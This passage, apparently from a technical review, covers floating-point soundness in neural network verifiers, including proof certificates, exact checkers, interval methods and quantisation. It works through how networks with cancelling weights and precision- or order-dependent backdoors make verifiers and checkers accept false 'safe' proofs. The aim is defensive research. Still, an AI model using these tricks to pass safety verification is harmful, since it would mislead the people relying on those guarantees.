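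Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that a certificate exists whenever the constraints conflict. A checker needs only the converse, that the constraints conflict whenever a certificate exists, which is easy to prove. If some x and y satisfied all three constraints, each expression would be at least zero, so their sum could not be −1.

Marabou uses a slightly different form, in which the constraints are equations plus a lower and an upper bound for every variable. The certificate has one multiplier per equation. In the example, y ≤ x becomes the equation x − y − s = 0, where s is an extra variable that must be at least 0. The checker adds up the multiplied equations and computes the largest value that the resulting expression can take within the bounds. In the example, this value is 1 − 2 − 0 = −1. The expression has to equal 0 but cannot exceed −1, so the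 constraints conflict.

This form lets a checker use multipliers that are slightly wrong. If rounding leaves a small remainder such as 10^−9·x, the checker adds the remainder's largest possible value to the total and accepts the certificate only if the total is still negative.

### The proof tree

A Farkas certificate applies only to linear constraints, so a proof about a ReLU network also needs case splits. The two-input network from the first section, with class A's constant score raised from 0.5 to 0.9, illustrates how a proof combines the two. At a radius of 0.1, the ReLU's input is x = 2p − 3q + 0.5, with p at most 0.6 and q at least 0.3, so its output y is at most 0.8. A counterexample would need y ≥ 0.9, so the network is robust.

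One proof splits on the ReLU. If it is inactive, y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.9 immediately. If it is active, y = x, and the following constraints conflict:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| y − 0.9 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| x − y = 0 | 1 |
| 2p − 3q + 0.5 − x = 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 − p ≥ 0 | 2 |
| q − 0.3 ≥ 0 | 3 |

The sum is −0.1 ≥ 0. This proof is a tree with one split and two leaves, each holding a contradiction. A proof for a larger network has the same structure, with a node for every split in the verifier's search.

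A verifier can often avoid a split by tightening a bound. In the example, the input bounds give x ≤ 0.8, which a certificate can prove. The ReLU then gives y ≤ 0.8, which contradicts y ≥ 0.9, so the verifier doesn't need to split. But no combination of linear equations proves the step from x to y, because that step depends on how a ReLU works. The proof therefore records it as a bound lemma, which consists of the new bound, the rule applied and the multipliers that prove x ≤ 0.8. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

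Producing the certificates takes little extra work, because Marabou's solver already reaches its conclusions by adding multiples of equations. Isac and colleagues modified the solver to record how it built each new equation from the original ones. A run may tighten bounds many thousands of times, so the solver stores only the multipliers that produced each variable's current lower and upper bounds, and overwrites them when a bound improves.

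The checker first compares the constraints at the top of the tree with the original query. It then confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU in the network, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that each leaf's certificate gives a contradiction.

If a leaf fails the check, it is unclear whether the solver found a real conflict but recorded inaccurate multipliers, or whether there is no conflict. The checker warns the user and passes the leaf to cvc5, a logic-based solver. Such solvers typically avoid rounding errors but are far too slow for whole networks. A single leaf is usually a much simpler problem.

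### 77 failures in 1.46 million leaves

In 2022 Isac and colleagues tested the system on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They checked four properties of each network, and Marabou returned "safe" for 113 of the 180 queries. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check.

That is about one leaf in 19,000, but a single bad leaf makes a proof incomplete, and 16 of the 113 proofs had at least one. Most of the 16 had only a few. One had many, and Isac and colleagues suspect that a numerical difficulty in the query itself was the cause.

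For all 77 leaves, cvc5 confirmed within 20 seconds that the constraints conflicted. Marabou's verdicts on these leaves were therefore correct and only its certificates were wrong, so a rejected proof is not evidence that the property is false.

Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking them usually took much less time than the original verification. But Isac and colleagues had switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown may be greater for someone who would otherwise run Marabou with all its methods on.

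### The cancelling weights under a checker

The leaves that passed were checked in floating-point arithmetic. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Marabou's own proof checker is written in C++ and uses floating point. It does far less arithmetic than the verifier, so there are fewer chances for error, but in Zombori and colleagues' small network, one rounding error in an addition is enough to cause a wrong result.

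In that network, class 1 wins when C is at least 1/3, and MIPVerify wrongly reports that this never happens. Let ω be 2^54 and let z be the input to C. For the case in which C is active, a solver that has lost the bias of 1 could offer this certificate:

| Constraint | Multiplier | Constant in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − B ≥ 0 | 2^54 | 2^54 |
| 2^54·B − 2^54 + 1 − z = 0 | 1 | −2^54 + 1 |
| z − 1/3 ≥ 0 | 1 | −1/3 |

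The terms in B and z cancel, leaving constants that add up to 2/3 in exact arithmetic. Since 2/3 ≥ 0 is true, there is no contradiction, and an exact checker rejects the certificate.

In binary64, the result depends on the order of addition. If the checker adds −2^54 and 1 first, rounding removes the 1, the total is −1/3, and the checker accepts a proof of a false claim. If it adds 2^54 and −2^54 first, it gets 2/3 and rejects the proof.

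No other multipliers would satisfy an exact checker. At x = 0.25, the network's real values are A = 0, B = 1 and C = 1. They satisfy every constraint, so no permitted combination of the constraints can be negative there. Case splits do not change this, because the counterexample falls on one side of every split. It therefore satisfies all the constraints at one of the leaves, and that leaf's certificate must fail. An exact solver given the failed leaf should find an input of class 1, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

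This protection depends on the checker receiving the correct constraints. As an earlier section described, the program that builds the constraints might add −2^54 to 1 and round the result to −2^54. The second constraint would then be 2^54·B − 2^54 − z = 0, and the multipliers in the table would give exactly −1/3. An exact checker would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would be about a different network. Ruling this out requires exact arithmetic from the moment a program reads the weights from the network file.

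Marabou's proofs do not start that early. In the 2022 system, preprocessing ran before proof production began, and the proofs did not cover it.

### A checker with exact arithmetic

In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra stores numbers with unlimited precision, so it doesn't round 2^54 + 1 to 2^54. It also lets programmers prove theorems about the program they run, rather than about a separate model of it.

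At that stage they had proved only some linear algebra facts that a full proof would need. On ACAS Xu proofs, the new checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ one, though it finished every example in under 40 minutes.

In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues published the full correctness proof in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no input satisfies the query. The argument starts at the leaves, where an accepted certificate rules out every solution. It then shows that any solution to the problem at a split must also solve one of the two problems below it. So if no leaf has a solution, neither does the original query.

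The theorem takes the query as given, including the network's weights and the lower and upper bounds on its hidden neurons. The verifier computes these bounds by propagating the input bounds through the network. If rounding made one of them too tight, the checker would not detect the error. In the cancelling-weights network, an upper bound of 0 on the input to C, instead of the correct 1, would let a false proof pass. Marabou also settles some queries during preprocessing and produces no proof for them.

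The 2025 checker does not verify bound lemmas. For their tests, Desmartin and colleagues switched off the Marabou optimisations that produce them. They tested the checker on two sets of small networks, one for avoiding vehicle collisions and one for robot navigation. The times are averages per query:

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
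| Verification by Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Check in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Check in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Exact checking took four to five times as long as reaching the verdict. It was roughly 900 to 8,000 times slower than the C++ check, based on these rounded averages. The test left out 50 proofs because their files were 5 megabytes or larger. Desmartin and colleagues attribute part of the slowness to Imandra's lists, which are convenient for proving theorems but slow to search, so better data structures could narrow the gap.

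The exact checker and the floating-point checker both accepted all 456 proofs. The tests did not include networks designed to exploit rounding, for which exact checking would matter most.

The later papers again give the attacks as one motive among several. Desmartin and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers can exploit bugs and numerical imprecision in verifiers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) cites Jia and Rinard for the same danger, but mentions implementation bugs before rounding. The checkers' experiments use ordinary benchmarks rather than the attacks.

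### Shorter proofs

Proof size is the main practical obstacle. It depends heavily on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Some proofs may have to be long, because a method that always produced short ones would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory.

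However, many of the proofs that Marabou writes are longer than necessary. Isac and colleagues found in 2025 that an average ACAS Xu proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Of the 180 queries, 57 exceeded the 16-gigabyte memory limit.

They shorten a proof by working backwards from its leaves. The certificate at each leaf relies on particular bounds. If a lemma supplied one of those bounds, the program keeps the lemma and traces what that lemma relied on in the same way. It deletes every lemma it does not reach.

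A second step removes lemmas that a certificate uses but does not need. Suppose the largest possible value at a leaf is −2, and removing one lemma's tighter bound raises it to −1. That value is still negative, so the proof works without the lemma.

The table compares the original system with the version that Isac and colleagues consider their best. The average sizes cover only queries that every version solved.

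| Benchmark | Average size before | Average size after | Queries proved safe before | Queries proved safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 82 | 96 |
| CORA (digit classifier) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 107 | 119 |
| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 163 | 160 |
| SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 196 | 215 |

On all six benchmarks, this version reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification usually took somewhat longer. On ACAS Xu, the first step alone did better than the full method. It eliminated all the memory failures and proved 107 queries safe, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

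If the checker rounds, the second step leaves the check less protected against rounding errors, because it moves the certificate's result closer to zero. A result of −2 stays negative after a sizeable error, but a result of −0.000001 might not. Isac and colleagues timed the shortened proofs on Marabou's own checker, not the exact one.

The networks verified this way are still small. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, and their largest network has 1,750 ReLUs, compared with 4,804 in WK17a, the digit classifier in which Zombori and colleagues hid their backdoor.

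### Proofs from MILP and branch-and-bound verifiers

The attacks succeeded against MIPVerify, which does not produce proofs. But its search is structured similarly to Marabou's. Fixing a ReLU's 0/1 variable is a case split, and when the solver abandons a branch as infeasible, Farkas multipliers could justify the decision. A full proof would also have to justify the bounds computed in presolve.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a verifier that takes certificates from an LP, MILP or logic-based solver and checks them using exact fractions. These include Farkas certificates, whose multipliers prove a contradiction, and dual bound certificates, whose multipliers prove a limit such as x ≤ 0.8.

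A dual bound certificate would expose the error in the cancelling-weights network. A solver that has lost the bias reports that the input to C is at most 0. Adding 2^54 times the constraint 1 − B ≥ 0 to the exact equation for that input proves only that it is at most 1, so the checker would reject the bound of 0.

The computation a check needs grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. With the check, the decision to discard a branch no longer depends on the solver's tolerances, but the solver has to export its multipliers. The alternative is an exact MILP solver, which the next section covers.

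Verifiers that rely on bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN, need another kind of proof step. They replace each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For a ReLU whose input lies between −0.2 and 0.8, for example, the upper line is y = 0.8x + 0.16. The checker would have to confirm that the bounds are correct and that this line is never below the ReLU between them. Isac and colleagues say that extending their method in this way is inherently more complex, and they leave it to future work, along with checking bound lemmas in Imandra.

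### Valid proofs for networks that fail

Marabou's proofs cover only ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions. The wrong "safe" verdicts that Zhou and colleagues obtained from Marabou were for vision transformers and networks with the curved tanh function, so proof checking could not have been applied to them.

Even a complete and correct proof applies only to the network as computed in real arithmetic. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical network, and that modelling a particular implementation remains a challenge for the whole field. Exact proof checking can therefore establish theoretical soundness but not practical soundness.

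Szász and colleagues' precision backdoor is active in binary32 but never switches on in real arithmetic. An exact checker would therefore have to accept a proof that the backdoor never switches on. Murray's exact certifier gave false guarantees for the same reason.

Exact checking would also miss many of the disguised networks in which Zombori and colleagues spread the large weight over extra layers. In those networks, the two exact products differ, which makes the "safe" verdict true in real arithmetic. The verdict therefore has a valid proof even though it is false for the network as it runs.

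## Verifiers and solvers that bound their own rounding error

A verifier can bound its own rounding error at every step and allow for it, rather than leave a proof checker to find the error afterward. Most methods that do this are designed for theoretical soundness, which means their "safe" verdicts hold for the network in real arithmetic. Fewer also allow for rounding in the network when it runs, which practical soundness requires.

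### Rounding outwards

Nearly all of these repairs use interval arithmetic with directed rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. Tsao and Talbot set out the rules. To add two intervals, a program adds their lower limits together and their upper limits together. To multiply them, it computes all four products of the limits and keeps the smallest and the largest. A ReLU replaces negative limits with 0, which involves no rounding.

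In the network with cancelling weights, rounding −2^54 + 1 to the nearest number loses the 1 and hides the counterexample. Rounding up gives −2^54 + 2 instead, so the upper limit on the input to neuron C is 2. This limit is loose, since the true maximum is 1, but it allows C to be positive and so doesn't rule out the counterexample.

Directed rounding widens the limits more when the numbers are larger, whereas ReluVal always adds the same constant.

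### A safe bound from an approximate solution

Directed rounding is harder to apply to a linear programming solver, because users usually cannot change the solver's code and intervals carried through its very many operations would grow too wide to be useful. Neumaier and Shcherbina's 2004 method leaves the solver unchanged and corrects its answer afterwards.

Suppose the problem is to minimise c·x, where Ax ≥ b and each variable x_i lies between l_i and u_i. Along with its solution, the solver returns an approximate multiplier for each constraint. Call the list of multipliers y, replace any negative entry with 0, and let r = c − Aᵀy. Every permitted x then satisfies

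c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ b·y + Σ min(r_i l_i, r_i u_i).

The equation only rewrites c·x. The inequality combines two facts. y·(Ax) is at least b·y because no multiplier is negative and Ax is at least b. Each r_i x_i is at least the smaller of r_i l_i and r_i u_i because x_i lies between l_i and u_i.

A poor choice of the multipliers y makes the bound loose but never false. Only the final formula needs directed rounding. The program computes r as an interval and rounds the total down.

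The minimum of x subject to 3x ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is 1/3, which binary floating point cannot represent exactly. Suppose the solver returns y = 0.3334.

- b·y is 0.3334, which is more than 1/3. A program that used this number as a lower bound would exclude the true solution.
- r is 1 − 3 × 0.3334 = −0.0002.
- The smaller of −0.0002 × 0 and −0.0002 × 1 is −0.0002.
- The safe bound is 0.3334 − 0.0002 = 0.3332, just below 1/3.

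The correction depends on the limits of the variables. If x could be as large as 10,000, the correction would be −2 and the bound about −1.67, which is true but useless. Without an upper limit on x, this y would give no bound. Robustness problems suit the method because their inputs are bounded, so every neuron is bounded too.

The same formula can test whether constraints conflict. With c = 0, it gives a lower bound on 0, so a positive result proves a conflict. An earlier section described a solver whose inexact multipliers left the inequality 10^−9·x ≥ 10^−6. If x is between 0 and u, the formula gives 10^−6 − 10^−9·u. For u = 0.8 this is positive, so the constraints do conflict. For u = 10^4 it is −9 × 10^−6, which doesn't prove a conflict, so the solver has to keep the branch.

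A MILP solver could run this test before it discards any branch. Each test takes about one multiplication by the constraint matrix, much less work than solving the linear program. The test would prevent the false "safe" verdicts that come from inexact multipliers and careless pruning. It would not help if presolve had already removed the counterexample, or if the program that wrote the constraints had rounded them wrongly.

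Jia and Rinard therefore recommend a conservative MILP solver only if the code that builds the problem uses equally conservative arithmetic. They describe the result as "sound and nearly complete". Near a class boundary, a conservative bound may be too loose to rule out a branch that contains no counterexample, and the verifier must then return "unknown".

### Exact mixed-integer programming

An exact solver stores numbers as fractions, so it finds the true answer to the problem it receives, but it can do some of its work in floating point. For example, Steffy and Wolter's 2013 method, developed within SCIP, takes multipliers from a floating-point solver and corrects them until they meet their conditions exactly. SCIP's standard release now includes an exact mode.

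Jia and Rinard considered an exact solver as a repair for complete verifiers and saw three obstacles.

The first is speed. Nobody had studied exact solving on problems as large as neural networks, and they expected it to be too slow. Exact numbers get longer as the calculation proceeds. Multiplying two binary32 numbers can produce 48 significant bits, and multiplying by a weight in the next layer can add 24 more. Murray reports that even a simpler task, calculating a sensitivity bound for the first layer of a CIFAR10 network in exact fractions, took tens of hours.

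The second obstacle is that the constraints must be exact as well. If a bound on a neuron is wrong, even an exact solver will solve the wrong problem. Jia and Rinard knew of no verifier that had tried to build its constraints exactly.

Third, the verdict would apply only to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep learning library that offers this.

No published neural network verifier appears to have adopted an exact MILP solver since. The closest is the 2025 proposal from the previous section, to take certificates from an ordinary solver and check them in rational arithmetic. An exact solver with exact constraints would defeat the original attack with cancelling weights and remove solver tolerances as a source of error. Like an exact proof checker, it would still fail to detect the backdoor that responds to binary32.

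### PyRAT and JET

PyRAT is a competitive verifier that uses directed rounding, but only on a CPU. It represents sets of values as zonotopes, shapes that capture how neurons depend on one another, and rounds their bounds outwards. The GPU version runs on PyTorch, which does not let a program choose the direction of rounding, so Tsao and Talbot conclude that this version lacks the guarantee that outward rounding provides. The limitation comes from PyTorch rather than the hardware, since Nvidia's GPUs have instructions that round up or down, and other verifiers use them.

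On a CPU, the cost is time. The processor rounds in one direction until the program changes a setting, and Tsao and Talbot blame frequent changes of this setting for PyRAT's slowness. With sound rounding switched on, it settled one of their nine test problems within five minutes. (A program can avoid many of the changes, because rounding a sum up is the same as reversing its sign, rounding down and reversing the sign again.)

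JET (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) was designed from the start for directed rounding on a GPU. To verify a property, it searches for numbers that satisfy the network's equations but violate the property. It handles max(x, 0) directly, so it does not need the 0/1 variables of the MILP encoding.

JET narrows the intervals by working through the equations in both directions. Suppose x = y + z, where x and z are between 0 and 1 and y is between 0.6 and 2. Then y = x − z is at most 1, and z = x − y is at most 0.4. In the same way, JET can use the requirement that the outputs violate the property to narrow the intervals of earlier neurons and even of the inputs.

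If an interval becomes empty, the region contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET runs the network on the midpoint of the remaining region. If the midpoint is not a counterexample, JET cuts the region in half along its widest input and repeats. It stops splitting any piece narrower than 10^−6 in every direction, and returns "unknown" if such a piece remains at the end.

JET should find a counterexample at its first attempt on the network with cancelling weights, provided it adds the terms in the network's order when it runs the network on the midpoint of the input range. Every input from 0 to 0.5 is a counterexample. Sound narrowing can lower the upper end of the range but cannot remove any counterexample, so the midpoint is at most 0.5. Tsao and Talbot did not test this network.

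JET never returned a "safe" verdict in their own test, so the test gives little evidence about those verdicts. On both the CPU and the GPU, JET found counterexamples to two of the nine problems and ran out of time on the other seven. They say it probably ran out of time because it breaks every long sum into many three-variable equations, which makes the problem much larger, and because plain intervals ignore the relations between neurons. IBEX, the established interval solver they had compared with Gurobi, crashed on these problems.

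PyRAT and JET are both designed to bound the real-number network. Their intervals also cover a deployed network that uses the same precision and order of addition, but neither design ensures that the deployed network does so.

### Allowing for each multiplication in the network

To cover the running network, a verifier has to add that network's rounding errors to its own. ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zurich that includes DeepPoly, does this with a method that Antoine Miné published in 2004 for analysing ordinary programs. Miné's method treats a floating-point operation as a real one plus a small unknown error. If the exact product of a weight and an input is p, the computed product is within

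u·|p| + v

of it. For binary32, u is 2^−24, and v is 2^−149, a tiny allowance for results close to zero.

For example, in the precision detector, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, widening the three products for binary32 adds an allowance of about 1 to each large term, so the sum lies between about −1 and 3. That range includes the 0 that a binary32 network computes, so the verifier can no longer prove that the backdoor stays off.

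The protection depends on choosing the right precision. Murray examined GPUPoly, ERAN's GPU version of DeepPoly, and found that it widens each product by one step of the precision the analysis uses. ERAN always runs the analysis in binary64, so its certificates apply to a network that runs in binary64 but not to one deployed in binary32. For the detector, the binary64 steps are about 4 × 10^−9, and the range stays close to 1.

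GPUPoly adds no error margin for rounding in the network's additions. It relies on doing the same additions itself with outward rounding. According to Murray, who takes the claim as given, GPUPoly's developers say that the certificates hold for any order of addition, but a simple sum casts doubt on this. Suppose a neuron adds one hundred 1s and 2^53 in binary64. A network that starts with 2^53 loses every 1 and gets 2^53. If the analysis adds the 1s first, it gets about 100. It then adds the large term, lowered by only one step to 2^53 − 1, and gets a lower bound of 2^53 + 98, which is above the network's result.

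DeepPoly is also incomplete, and RefinePoly, which adds a MILP solver to it, gave false proofs on the backdoored digit classifier. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents FMIPVerify, a tool that first replaces the floating-point network with one that computes in intervals of real numbers wide enough to contain the rounded results. It then encodes the new network as a MILP problem.

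In outline, an equation such as x = 2p − 3q + 0.5 becomes two inequalities that let x differ from the right-hand side by up to the largest possible rounding error. The solver then searches over every result the running network could compute, plus some it could not.

Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify is significantly better than MIPVerify at verifying the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks. Its wider constraints cover rounding in the network but not in the solver. If the solver uses ordinary floating point, its tolerances and pruning errors can still produce a false "safe", unless its decisions are checked with something like Neumaier and Shcherbina's bound. The method has also been limited to small problems; according to Murray, the tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

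All these allowances assume that the network multiplies and adds in the straightforward way. Jia and Rinard point out that the Winograd algorithm, or an accelerator with lower precision, would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. They suggest that every sound verifier should state which implementations its results cover.

### A Lipschitz certifier with an error bound

Murray takes a simpler route, which avoids both a solver and a separate allowance for each product. The exact certifier described earlier accepts an image if its margin exceeds L × ε, the most that the real-number margin can change within the radius. The new certifier requires

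margin > L × ε + E1 + E2.

E1 bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E2 bounds it at every other image within the radius. The certifier needs both because L applies only to the real-number network. It starts with the margin that the running network computed and subtracts E1 to get a lower bound on the real-number margin. It then subtracts L × ε to get a lower bound on the real-number margin at any other image within the radius, and E2 to get a lower bound on the margin the running network would compute there.

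The certifier bounds the error layer by layer, starting from zero error at the input. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly the most its weights can stretch a vector, and it adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier also checks at each layer that no result can exceed the largest number the format can hold.

These bounds, which hold for any order of addition, explain why the certifier rejects the altered models with biases of a million. The last hidden layer of the MNIST model has 128 neurons, so its output vector has a length of about 11 million. If the relevant output weights have a combined length of 1, the rounding error added in the last layer alone can be about 87. At the normal radii, the certifier accepted no images on any of the three altered models. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found on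 the ordinary models.

No one has run it on the other published attacks, but it should resist them. Cancelling weights of 2^54 make L enormous if they multiply the input, or the error bounds enormous if they multiply a constant. Backdoors that detect the order of addition or the use of binary32 also need large cancelling terms. The margin on Jia and Rinard's borderline images is too small to pass.

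The guarantee covers networks of fully connected ReLU layers that round every operation to the nearest floating-point number. Murray expects it to extend to convolutions, but expects fused operations and specialised hardware to need further work. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the certification program is unverified Python.

### How many certificates it loses

The stricter test rejects some images that the exact certifier accepts. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify for six networks running in binary32. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

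| Test set | Real arithmetic only | With error bounds | With error bounds and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The last column uses a second run of each network in binary64. The certifier estimates the error in the binary32 result by taking the difference between the two runs and adding a very small term for binary64 error. The second run also gives the actual size of the numbers in each layer, so the certifier can replace its worst-case estimates with tighter ones.

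CIFAR10 loses by far the most because its images are large relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the image, while L × ε grows with the radius. The length of a CIFAR10 image is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses about one percentage point.

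Precision matters even more. Including the error bounds did not reduce the number of certified inputs in binary64, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier could not certify any input. A user who can run a network in binary64 therefore gives up almost nothing to get this guarantee, but deployed networks increasingly use shorter formats.

Certification takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, but the certifier must first bound how much each layer can stretch a vector, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes per network. This calculation took tens of hours for CIFAR10 in exact fractions. Murray does most of it in binary64, adds a bound on the rounding error, and finishes in under 20 seconds.

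Murray also compared the certifier with GPUPoly. The figures below are the percentages of test images that each tool certified and found to be correctly classified.

| Test set | Murray, real | Murray, binary32 | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, binary32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
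| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The binary32 figures for GPUPoly come from Murray's modified version, which calculates in binary64 but widens each product to allow for binary32 rounding. It does not fully allow for rounding in binary32 additions, so a sound version could only do worse. GPUPoly's own binary32 setting certified 90.46% on MNIST and almost nothing on the other four. Murray attributes the losses to GPUPoly's rounding allowances multiplying as it traces each neuron back through the layers. GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

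The comparison favours Murray's certifier because it depends on L, and all five networks come from a training method that keeps L small. But it also favours GPUPoly, which had to cover only a box inside Murray's region, so its certificates are weaker. The drop from the real to the binary32 column is more informative than the difference between the tools, since it compares each tool with itself on the same networks.

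### Checking the network as a program

Another approach is to write the network as a C program and give it to a general-purpose program verifier. The C code specifies the number format and the order of operations, so in principle the verifier can reason about exactly what the computer does, including absorption, precision detectors and order detectors.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) use SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), to show why rounding error matters. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In binary32, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.0000029. Adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up by enough to reduce the quotient.

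They tested eight program verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known answers. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of their definite verdicts was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

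Missing definitions of mathematical functions such as tanh were one suspected cause, but it made little difference when Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for them. They also found that most of the tools improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark.

These wrong verdicts show that a method can model floating-point arithmetic faithfully in principle and still be unreliable in practice. The guarantee also applies only to the C program, not to a GPU library that groups the additions differently or to code from a compiler allowed to reorder them.

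The Szeged group that created the environment backdoors is working on verifiers that account for the order of addition directly. Szász (2026) presents two, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, in the slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, and says that only they can bound the effects of the group's backdoors. That claim may be too strong, since the error bounds in Murray's certifier also hold for every order of addition. The slides give no running times or certification rates, and in February 2026 the work was still being prepared for publication.

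A safety proof for a network that controls a machine can treat rounding as one more disturbance. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) starts from proofs that such a system stays safe indefinitely, assuming the network computes in exact real arithmetic, and extends them to systems with limited errors in sensing, actuation and computation. The controller can then round differently on different hardware, as long as its error stays within the limit. This still requires a proof that the error of the network in use stays within the limit, and a network with cancelling weights could exceed it.

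### Networks that compute in whole numbers

The remaining fix is to change the network instead of the verifier. A quantised network stores its weights and activations as small integers, often 8-bit. Integer addition is exact in any order unless a total overflows, so the verifier and the running network can compute the same function.

Jia and Rinard describe how to get the same result on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of a step s0 and every weight is a multiple of a step s1, then every exact sum is a multiple of s0 × s1. As long as the rounding error is always less than half of s0 × s1, rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value.

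For example, steps of 1/256 for activations and 1/64 for weights make every sum a multiple of 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. Any implementation, including a faster method such as Winograd, then gives the same answer after the correction if its error is below 0.00003. This error bound can be very loose, so it is much easier to prove than the tight bounds a floating-point verifier needs.

Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, are the extreme case of quantization. Jia and Rinard note that verification of these networks is both sound and complete. They also observed in 2021 that researchers had paid much less attention to training and verifying quantized networks than ordinary ones.

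Quantisation blocks every attack in the earlier sections that depends on floating-point addition, including the borderline images. But a total in a quantised network may wrap around to a wrong value if it exceeds the format's range, and the verifier has to rule this out. Some quantised networks also use floating-point scale factors between layers, where rounding can occur again.

A MILP-based verifier could encode a quantised network's whole numbers, but if its solver uses floating point, the solver's tolerances could still cause errors. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) verified image networks they had quantised with PyTorch. They added gradient-based search and bound propagation, which let them handle larger networks than earlier methods could, and faster.

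The main drawback of quantisation is lower accuracy. Szász notes that many studies have found considerable losses when a network moves to lower precision, although the smaller network also runs faster. Quantisation also produces a new network, which has to be verified from scratch because a proof about the original does not apply to it.
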